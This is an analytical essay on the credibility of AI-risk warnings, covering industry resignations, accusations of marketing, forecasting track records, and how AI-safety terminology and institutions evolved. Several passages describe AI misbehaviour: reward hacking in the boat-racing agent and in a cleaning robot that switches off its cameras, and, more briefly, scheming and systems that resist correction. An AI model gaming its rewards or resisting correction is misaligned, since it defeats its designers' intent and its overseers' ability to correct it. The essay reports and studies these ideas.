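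Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply to the marketing charge, which he considers plainly false, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He is a blogger with a side in the dispute, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI takeover. He makes three points that can be checked.

Alexander overstates his case when he says that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. University researchers interviewed in 2025 doubted explosive growth in AI more than company researchers did, and Hinton, whom Alexander counts as independent, had worked at Google for a decade. But the AI Impacts survey did find widespread concern among researchers, many of them academics with no shares to promote, so a wish to sell cannot be the only explanation for the warnings.

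Alexander also points out that the executives were worried before they had companies, so they cannot have invented the fear to sell their products. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others that produced a 62-page transcript. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he spoke on a podcast about getting organisations to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

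The fear could still have proved useful later. Seymour, who does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, argues that the danger serves as the companies' justification for building the technology, since worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. Investors may also have favoured founders who believed they were working on the most important invention in history. In that case nobody would be lying, but the industry would have selected leaders who would give such warnings anyway. A long-held belief is good evidence of sincerity, but each repetition is less informative, because someone who has warned since 2013 would very probably warn in 2026 whatever had happened in between. Amodei's change of mind between January and September is more informative, because he had said beforehand that he lacked strong enough evidence for drastic measures.

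Alexander's third point is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in the autumn partly support him. The warnings led to an attack on the companies by the president, a bill with prison sentences and an awkward time to sell shares. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had blamed incendiary talk by "doomers" after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. It would be odd for a company to use doom as a sales strategy while its chief lobbyist complained about it, though he could object to inflammatory language and still welcome milder warnings.

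Marketing may therefore explain some of the phrasing and timing of executives' warnings, but it is a poor explanation for why they give warnings at all. A company's actions are a better guide to how seriously it takes its own warnings. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*, a Czech article, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test one of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The newspaper suggested that pressure from the American government might be the reason, but this is unconfirmed. If the refusal was Anthropic's own choice, it would be a good reason to doubt the company's commitment to outside scrutiny, but it would not make the model any safer.

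### Jacob Coxon, who left

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned on 8 September after three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. According to Computertrends, he wrote that many people at OpenAI did not grasp how much was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic did. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in public, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

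Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Alexander puts his likely loss in the millions of dollars. But Mills also reported that Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. If warnings of doom raise the value of AI companies, he could still profit from those shares, and if they lead to a slowdown, he could lose more. Either way, he would have made more by waiting two months and then saying the same thing.

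His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people have given up careers and fortunes for mistaken beliefs. A resignation is also weaker evidence when many people could have resigned. Suppose 3,000 people work at such companies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting with a dire public warning even if no danger exists. The chance that at least one of them does so is 95%. A single resignation should therefore shift a listener's view only a little, even if the person is honest. Several resignations are stronger evidence, and NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists earlier ones, including those of Jan Leike, who said on leaving OpenAI in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that the world was in peril. Alexander writes that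 Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Coxon could also testify to fairly little. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what pressure would make companies do later. He added that people at the labs sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on. These are useful observations about a workplace, but four months at Anthropic did little to qualify him to forecast that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

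The public response had little to do with such distinctions. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his thread had drawn 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's. Leike had been far more senior and had led a safety team, so credentials cannot explain the difference. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) offers the more plausible explanation that people had been giving warnings for years to an unreceptive public, which the Hugging Face break-in and other news had made receptive by September.

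Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so his defence of Coxon deserves attention. He wrote that Coxon was acting genuinely, that established researchers had vouched for him, and that it was useless to try to discredit him through details of his account or his personal life. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and Lambert suspected that he had also told advocacy groups in advance. On the same day, Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Lambert thought this looked like a well-run campaign but was more likely ordinary media work that succeeded beyond anyone's expectations. Even a carefully planned campaign would explain only why so many people heard the warning, and would not show that the warning was wrong.

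Amodei's response made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled outsider. According to paddo, he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". They differ over what to do, since Amodei continues the work that Coxon left.

### Evan Hubinger, who stayed

Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, made his statement within hours of Coxon's. It contains two claims that call for different treatment. One was that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. As the head of its alignment science team, he was as well placed as anyone to know, and he was admitting to a failure in his own area. An advertisement would have presented the problem as under control, and The Information reported in *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* that his warning might complicate the company's share sale.

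He also claimed that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Computertrends, citing The Next Web, described this as his personal estimate, not a company forecast, and noted that many researchers put the risk much lower or at zero. His job gives him less of an advantage in judging this claim, because access to Anthropic's models can show him how they behave now, but not whether governments will step in or what a system nobody has built would do.

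According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he was also worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected. Two months later, findings about Anthropic from METR, an outside organization, broadly supported that claim. This gives listeners reason to trust him somewhat more about what happens inside the company, but METR did not test his 10% estimate.

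Critics asked why Hubinger and his colleagues stayed at Anthropic. Zeteo remarked that producing a plan for alignment was presumably his job. When his colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, the outlet wondered whether he would still feel that way once the share sale brought in billions. That's a fair question about Thomas, because promising a future sacrifice is much easier than making one, as Coxon did.

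Someone can also believe the warning and stay at a lab. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk, according to Smartmania. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, thinks companies could simply stop and that they exaggerate how much competition traps them. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, responded to the charge that such warnings are marketing by telling viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

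Lambert has a different worry about insiders. He and his friends outside the two leading companies find that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" and are often out of touch, which he expects to distort their forecasts. This is probably the best reputational argument against insiders, because these traits would make honest mistakes more likely even in someone who gave away all their shares. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior people in the field tend to be more worried. That could be because knowledge increases concern, or because believers are more likely to stay long enough to become senior.

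### Whether changing the messenger changes minds

Attacking a speaker can make audiences doubt the claim. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave scientific claims to 439 college students in one experiment and 199 adults in another. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist who made it, or both. Attacks on the scientist appeared to reduce belief about as much as attacks on the evidence. A politician who wants people to ignore a warning about AI can therefore attack the person who gave it, without learning how AI systems are trained.

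These results do not prove that the participants were irrational, since most of them could not check the science and had reason to consider a scientist's conflict of interest. But it would be a mistake to give the conflict the same weight after someone else has confirmed the finding.

Few experiments on AI have varied the speaker. The scientist and the journalist in Brodeur's experiment were about equally persuasive, but neither had an obvious stake in AI's energy use. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), randomly assigned each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Because each author wrote a different passage, the design cannot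 separate the effect of Russell's reputation from the effect of what he wrote.

The most suggestive evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious held in 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants reacted to a script in favour of AI safeguards as they heard it. In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Party loyalty doesn't obviously explain the difference, since Musk had spent heavily to get Trump elected.

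For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and calls this a "sizable persuasive effect."

This fits the distinction between testimony and evidence well. In July, participants had to decide whether to trust three rich men. In August, they heard about an event that somebody could look up. But focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one version or the other. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes, or a different mix of participants,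 could have contributed to the result.

The executives' endorsement may not have been necessary. First-round participants supported the six policies in the script, such as compulsory incident reports and testing by the Department of Energy, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A cleaner test would give everyone the same warning about an unreleased model and randomly attribute it to the company's chief executive, an employee who had resigned, a university professor or a campaign group. If the accusation that such warnings are marketing puts people off, the warning should be least persuasive when attributed to the chief executive.

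### Track records

A speaker's record of past predictions is a fairer basis for judging them than their motives, because it shows how often they have been wrong, whatever the reason. Both sides of the debate over AI risk have made predictions that turned out to be wrong.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs of news or fiction. It withheld the full version, saying people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and many headlines called the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders, and Alexander writes that he constantly insisted during his years there that its work was too dangerous to release.

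Sceptics can fairly cite GPT-2 as a case of exaggerated alarm, since hobbyists now run far stronger models on their own computers. But OpenAI delayed the release for nine months to watch for abuse, which is different from predicting disaster. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was unsure, and feared fraud and propaganda rather than extinction.

The March 2023 pause letter is harder to judge. It warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and described a race to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could reliably control. Serazio notes how closely it resembles the warnings of September 2026, which came after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. No laboratory paused and no catastrophe followed, so GPT-4's successors were not as dangerous over the next few months as some signatories feared. However, the letter gave no date for a disaster, and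 its description of systems that their makers cannot reliably control looks more accurate after July 2026 than it did before. Musk had a clear conflict of interest when he signed, because he was setting up his own AI company, which would have benefited if the leaders had stopped for six months. That is a good reason to discount his signature, but not Bengio's.

People who expected progress to stall have done worse at predicting AI's abilities. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a vastly larger model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions. In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. Marcus can reply that he was writing mainly about reliability, and language models still make things up. Superforecasters and AI specialists both predicted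 that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad years later than it did.

One sceptical forecast has held up. None of the 80 AI fellows who answered Etzioni's survey in 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in September 2026. Hinton, now the most prominent person to warn of the danger, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, but radiologists are still in demand. Christiano, who also warns of the danger, erred in the opposite direction and expected slower progress than there was.

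On the whole, people who took rapid progress seriously have the better record on what AI can do, while those who doubted it have the better record on how quickly AI changes jobs and institutions. Lambert concedes that many insiders "have been right again and again" about capabilities, better than he would have guessed himself, but says this does not make their next forecast right. He expects self-improvement to be "lossy", with human bottlenecks and uneven abilities limiting what AI contributes to its own development. The insiders' successes support the first step of the case for danger, that AI may come to surpass people. They are little evidence about whether a superhuman system would resist correction, because predictions about that have not yet been tested.

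### Whether false alarms cost credibility

Anyone who says that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade risks looking foolish if it doesn't. Advocates sometimes worry that a few failed predictions would discredit the whole subject, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Research on natural disasters is mixed on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where recent warnings had more often been false, which suggests that residents had stopped taking cover. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who studied coastal residents' responses to two hurricanes in 1996, found little sign that a false alarm over the first had made people ignore evacuation orders for the second. The residents seemed to understand that a reasonable forecast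 could still be wrong. Neither case is very close to AI, because tornado warnings come several times a year and residents learn within an hour whether a warning was right.

Opponents can also keep citing a failed warning for a long time. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times list the global population explosion among the fears that did not come true. In a 1968 book, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and critics of environmentalists still bring him up. Yet governments passed many of their main environmental laws in the years just after the book, so any loss of credibility came too late to stop them. The optimists also list the Y2K bug, but that warning may have prevented the failures it predicted, since programmers spent years repairing old software before 2000.

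There is little direct evidence about AI. No catastrophe followed the pause letter, but conservatives were about as worried about the end of humanity in September 2026 as in 2023, and liberals were much more worried. If the earlier alarm reduced the field's credibility with the public, later events more than made up for it. Lambert's image of matches on damp ground suggests that most people had not noticed the earlier warnings, so they could hardly hold them against anyone. Politicians and journalists did notice the warnings and may remember them longer.

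Ten years without a catastrophe would also be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Suppose a listener is evenly split between two views: that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and that it has none. Survival has a 90% probability under the first view and 100% under the second, so if everyone is still alive after ten years, the listener's confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Hubinger could therefore keep his estimate almost unchanged, which makes it hard to hold him to account.

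Listeners can learn much more from predictions that could clearly be proved wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Coxon predicted that AI systems would soon break into any computer, transform whole fields overnight and gain real power. If he had given a date and said what would count as real power, people could have judged in two or three years whether to keep listening to him. The same applies to sceptics who say that recursive self-improvement will stall.

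## How the wish to be believed shaped the field's language and institutions

People who fear a catastrophe from AI have long known that listeners judge them as well as their arguments. Over 25 years they have renamed their subject several times, and governments have since renamed it too. Some of the new names won over researchers and officials who would have ignored the old ones, but also made it harder to tell what anyone was worried about.

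### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

| Term | Early user | What the term suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | a machine that wants good things for people |
| AI safety engineering | Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, 2011 | a branch of engineering, like making aircraft safe |
| Value alignment | Stuart Russell, about 2014 | a gap between a machine's objective and what people want |
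| Robust and beneficial AI | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | an aim that no AI researcher would oppose |
| AI security | British government, February 2025 | protection from criminals and hostile states |
| Pacing the frontier | employees of AI companies, July 2026 | controlling the speed of development without stopping it |

Yudkowsky used "Friendly", capitalised, as a technical term for a machine whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote itself. To most readers, it sounded like a description of how polite a robot was. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It changed its name partly because Singularity University had bought its annual conference and people confused the two organisations, but the new name also sounded more like that of a laboratory.

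"Alignment" did better because researchers could use it without believing in superintelligence. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Anyone could see that the agent's objective did not match its designers' wishes, whether or not they believed AI might end the world.

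"Alignment" then came to mean something less ambitious. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had written about aligning superintelligence with human interests. In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, which would include an AI that loyally serves a dictator. By 2022 OpenAI was using "aligning" for training a model to follow instructions. Some people who feared extinction, including Zvi, began calling their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name companies were unlikely to use in their marketing.

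### Recasting the fear as machine learning research

In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (negative side effects).
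- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras (reward hacking).
- It has to learn which objects people want thrown away, although nobody has time to check each one (scalable oversight).
- It should try new ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

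An engineer can simulate each of these, count the failures and publish the result. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces several of the problems back to older fears. The vase comes from Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them. Scalable oversight is a small version of the question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. But Amodei and his colleagues mentioned superintelligence mainly to say that people could discuss accidents usefully without such extreme scenarios, and that dwelling on them could make the discussion speculative.

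*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The later survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. A researcher could support all of that and still find the idea of extinction from AI absurd. The paper acknowledges that differences in how the two surveys defined safety may explain the rise.

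The best count of published work is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Most of the growth came after 2023, so ChatGPT probably contributed more to it than a paper published in 2016.

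Of the 2,182 safety papers in the whole period, 72% were mainly about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling a model that may be working against its users. Silva and Oduro point out that this bears little resemblance to the case the field makes in public. However, they assigned each paper one main subject, and a researcher may study the inside of a model in order to catch it scheming. They also left out company reports and papers that no conference had accepted, where much of the work on scheming appears. Their count is therefore a better guide to how researchers present their work to reviewers than to why they do it.

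The recasting left out two ideas that the argument for existential risk depends on. One is a failure that nobody can undo, unlike a broken vase, which people can replace. The other is a system that resists correction. A student could work on safe exploration for years without meeting either idea. This may partly explain why so few of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence.

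### Institutions outside the universities

Until recently most academics saw alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. People who feared AI built their own training programmes, forums and non-profit laboratories instead of waiting for universities to change their minds.

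In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' papers on safety in the evenings. The student's worry, career and reading all come from the same community. Money also helped the community, particularly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects shortly before his exchange went bankrupt.

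The account explains well how a small group kept an unpopular idea alive, but does not test whether the idea is wrong. Many students of climate science also find their friends, books and jobs through people who share their concern. The article appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's editors as believing that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications, so the editors were already critical of the industry. Ahmed has since begun interviewing members of the community, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025).

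Whether outsiders check the community's results matters more, and often they do not. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities usually gave three reasons for not publishing in ordinary venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

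That is a reasonable complaint from someone who expects superintelligence soon, but peer review is one reason strangers trust scientists. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming models to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers badly wanted apes to talk and saw more meaning in the apes' signs than was there. Summerfield and his colleagues want stricter experiments because they take scheming seriously.

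The funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient also funds. A donor who believes in the danger has less reason to demand proof of it than a sceptical government agency does. Universities have become more welcoming to the field, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

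### How the definition decides what researchers find

Some researchers want AI safety to be less closely associated with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that this association may exclude engineers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of extinction.

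Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 for papers on AI that also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others from the references of 11 influential papers. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383 and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails on blurred pictures. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers on existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues the long tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe.

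The search terms partly determined that conclusion. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noisy data, some by people who have never thought of themselves as part of AI safety. The review also left out the forums where much of the argument about extinction takes place. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrower definition, based on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, which excluded ordinary robustness. Although neither study establishes which definition is right, a person who wants AI safety to look like respectable engineering can cite the broad review, and a person who wants it to look like a narrow sect can cite Silva and Oduro.

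### How separate safety and ethics have become

Roytburg and Miller measured how often the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together by counting co-authors. They didn't count citations, so their study doesn't show who reads whom. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

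In 83.1% of collaborations, both people came from the same field. If two groups of similar size worked together at random, the figure would be about 50%. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking one field to the other. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random across the same network, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of these chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect everyone in the network, and has little to do with the split between the fields.

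There is moderate evidence that safety and ethics researchers are separated. 16.9% of them could reach each other within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. But 51% of the authors had used keywords from both fields, which fits badly with the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

The vocabularies differ more clearly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 by safety laboratories and researchers. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" distinguished the ethics papers, while words such as "catastrophic" and "backdoor" distinguished the safety papers. Both fields study how to explain what a model does, but an ethics researcher may ask whether someone who was refused a loan can use the explanation, while a safety researcher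 wants to know which parts of the network produced the answer.

Over time the safety papers have become more similar to the average ethics paper, with less movement the other way. The fields could be converging, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike. They want both sides to look for shared problems instead of trying to discredit each other, refusing to engage, or attending the same conferences and talking past each other.

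Presenting safety as a technical subject may have made that harder. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several studies had found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are safety measures, treat speakers of African American English unfairly, but the researchers presented this as an ethics problem.

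Silva and Oduro attribute this to the field's intellectual roots, which they, like Gebru and Torres, trace to eugenics. Their counts cannot establish that cause, because an ordinary division of labour, in which people send work on racial bias to reviewers who know the subject, would produce much the same numbers. They also acknowledge that their instructions led the language models to put most work on social bias in the ethics category, though they checked the wording of the abstracts separately.

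Still, the boundary has practical effects. Many AI companies publish safety frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that require them to add safeguards. Most cover weapons, hacking and loss of control. Silva and Oduro mention only two, from Nvidia and Cohere, that cover discrimination. A developer's framework would usually not require it to act if its model treated Black job applicants unfairly, though anti-discrimination law might.

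### Governments change the name

The British government called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. "Safety" then became an awkward word for governments that wanted investment, and France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, while India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name more than its work when it became the AI Security Institute. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from its concerns and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but its technical work had mostly been about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards from the start. It also kept studying loss of control. Summerfield and his colleagues wrote *Lessons from a Chimp* at the institute, and in July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, with £15 million for alignment research. Ministers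 announced the new name three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so they may have had Washington partly in mind.

The American institute changed more. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's outside partners had received new instructions, which omitted earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests whether models help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It now also assesses foreign models and is supposed to defend American companies against foreign rules. According to *Transformer*, Christiano headed its safety work after the change, so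 the centre kept some of its old expertise.

"Security" usually means protection from an enemy. The word fits threats from hackers and terrorists, and makes it easier for a defence ministry to pay attention. It fits loss of control less well, because there may be no enemy until a developer builds an AI system that becomes one.

When Trump signed the accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026, the White House adopted the AI risk field's term without its conclusion. Bostrom had made the word familiar as the name of something that people did not know how to build safely. By 2026 it was also a selling point, and Meta had named its AI division Superintelligence Labs the year before. The accord allows companies to build superintelligence if they accept voluntary audits, while Sanders's bill would prohibit it.

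"Pacing" is similarly flexible. The 2023 letter called for a pause, which plainly means stopping for a while. Pacing can mean anything from a short delay to a near halt, which probably helped Altman and Musk endorse Amodei's essay so quickly. Legislators who want to put pacing into law will have to define how fast is too fast, and they can learn little from the endorsements about what the companies would accept.

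### Respectability or candour

People in the field disagree about how much they should adapt to their listeners. Those who favour caution fear ridicule, with some reason. In March 2023 a reporter at a White House briefing asked about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Two months later, after Hinton and the heads of the leading companies had signed the extinction statement, a reporter raised the subject again and the press secretary answered seriously. The claim was about as blunt both times but came from different people, which suggests that the support of respected figures may protect a speaker from ridicule better than mild language does.

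They also fear that strong language will turn AI into a partisan issue. YouGov found that liberals have become much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, but that change came after years of warnings of every kind, a summer of break-ins and Trump's attacks. Nobody can say how much of it campaigners' language caused. The three drawbacks in *AI Safety for Everyone* are plausible too, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh present them as possibilities, and a review of technical papers cannot measure how the public reacts.

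MIRI argues for speaking bluntly about AI risk. By 2024 it had concluded that its technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and its communications strategy that year aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. On this view, a person who fears extinction but talks only about fraud or bias misleads listeners, who will reasonably propose remedies for those problems. If everyone softens the message, politicians may also conclude that experts are not very worried.

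There is some evidence that softening happens. Coxon said executives chose their public words to sound sensible. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said this scrutiny affected which projects people were willing to start. According to another account from inside the company, claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. The last two accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but they describe how the public could hear less alarm than researchers feel.

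It is much harder to show that plain speaking would have brought earlier action. Soares relies largely on his own conversations, and ControlAI's list of British parliamentarians has no comparison group. ControlAI could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning legislators a briefing on either extinction or security, then comparing how many in each group support the same measure.

The argument also treats being frank about the danger and proposing a bold remedy as the same thing. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction but not the 2025 call for a prohibition. Amodei's September essay was frank about the danger and asked for much less than a halt. Company leaders, at least, seem to object more to the demand for a ban than to the description of the danger. This is unsurprising, since a ban would close their businesses, and it gives campaigners no reason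 to avoid saying "extinction" to anyone else.

Cautious papers like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* helped put people who shared the fear into companies, universities and government offices. Some of them, including Amodei, went on to build the systems they had warned about. MIRI's supporters can fairly count that among the drawbacks of becoming respectable, though nobody knows whether other people would have built those systems anyway if the field had been blunter.

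### The turn to campaigning

In June 2025, Social Change Lab argued in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence, that there was no mass movement to hold AI to account. It listed five things that movements need: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. It said that people still liked their chatbots more than they feared them, and that attention to Hinton's warnings had faded with the news cycle.

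Eighteen months later, most of the list was in place. The grievance was about electricity bills rather than extinction. The trigger was the Hugging Face break-in, which looked nothing like the weapons failure or economic crisis that Social Change Lab had imagined. Public First had tens of millions of dollars to spend on candidates, Irreplaceable was paying for a national campaign, and Congress had a new caucus on the subject. The movement still lacked a leader whom most people could name.

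Campaigners can point to more volunteers, larger marches and bills that would have seemed fanciful in 2024, but not yet to a federal law. The effect of campaigning is also hard to separate from that of the break-in and the resignations, because they all came within a few months of each other.

Campaigners have less control over their message than researchers do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants, and describes a March rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. AI-generated coverage of the rally pictured a dense crowd and a banner about saving jobs. After a decade of learning to sound like engineers, the field now needs people who have never read a machine learning paper, and many of them will join out of concern for jobs, children or electricity bills. Leicht's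 worry that founders can lose control of their movements applies here, and the broad list of complaints on Pull the Plug's invitation suggests that this has already begun.

Irreplaceable took as its model the nuclear freeze movement, which had mixed results. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze the following year. The freeze never became policy, although some historians credit the movement with pushing Ronald Reagan towards arms talks.
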